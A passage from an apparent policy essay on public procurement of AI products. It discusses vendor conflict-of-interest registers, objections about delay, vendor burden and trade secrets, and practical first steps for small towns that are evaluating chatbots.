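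Other ties are less obvious and easier to avoid. A consultant who helps write the requirements might earn commission from a vendor, a vendor might pay for an official's conference trip, or a university tester might have a grant from the company whose product they are testing. A register that covers these ties could lead people to give them up, as the advisers did in the dots experiment. The register should also include the slides and any draft wording the vendor sent for meetings, so that rivals, journalists and researchers can compare them with the tender.

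### Objections

The first objection is delay. The list, the questions and the calls to other customers could add several weeks to a purchase while residents wait on the phone. Some of this work replaces later work, because the city has to write requirements anyway. The rest adds time, so the effort should depend on the harm a wrong answer could do. Price is a poor guide to that harm, because a chatbot that costs a few dollars can still answer questions about housing benefit. An assistant that drafts internal emails may need only the list.

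Requests for written answers and evidence also burden small vendors more than large ones, which have staff to handle them. If fifty cities each sent a different questionnaire, they could drive small companies out of the market and leave buyers with fewer views of risk. A common set of questions that vendors answer once and then update would remove much of that burden. Requiring an independent audit from every bidder would be harder to justify. The city can instead run its own fifty questions on each product at its own expense, which burdens small vendors no more than large ones.

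Vendors will also object that their methods are trade secrets. The vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed were most protective of their prompts, how they adapt models and their internal rules of thumb. A city can usually do without these details, but it needs to know how often the product gets a benefit deadline wrong and whether it does worse for some groups of residents. If a vendor keeps even those results secret, the city can record the refusal and run the test itself.

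Vendors may say less if the city writes everything down, and this objection is harder to answer. One of the vendors who worried about public records laws also told the researchers that sharing more had brought better opportunities, so publicity doesn't stop every vendor from sharing. But the city will probably lose some frank warnings, and where records laws are strong, it can't promise to keep them private.

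The city could compromise by letting vendors talk informally and publishing only the questions, whether each vendor answered them, and the changes to the requirements. It would then need a rule for what it hears in private. It could act at once on a vendor's warning about its own product, as the American city did with its drones, but wait for someone without a stake to confirm any remark that would remove or soften a risk. This would make risks easier to add than to drop, so the list may grow too long. The city can deal with that by reviewing the list after a year of use, when it has its own figures.

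### Where a small buyer should start

A town with one IT manager can't run audits or pay for expert advisers, but it can write the dated list, send ten written questions to every vendor, call one former customer that the vendors didn't suggest, and keep a one-page change record. Open Contracting Partnership's *Who to involve* says that buyers without in-house expertise can ask nonprofits, people in their community or more experienced buyers for help, and should think about which products they can realistically manage.

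If there is time for only one of these safeguards, it should be the list, because the questions and the change record both depend on it. The IT manager could ask a caseworker and a call centre supervisor for the five most damaging wrong answers that anyone gave residents last year, and email them to the town's auditor before replying to the first vendor's invitation.
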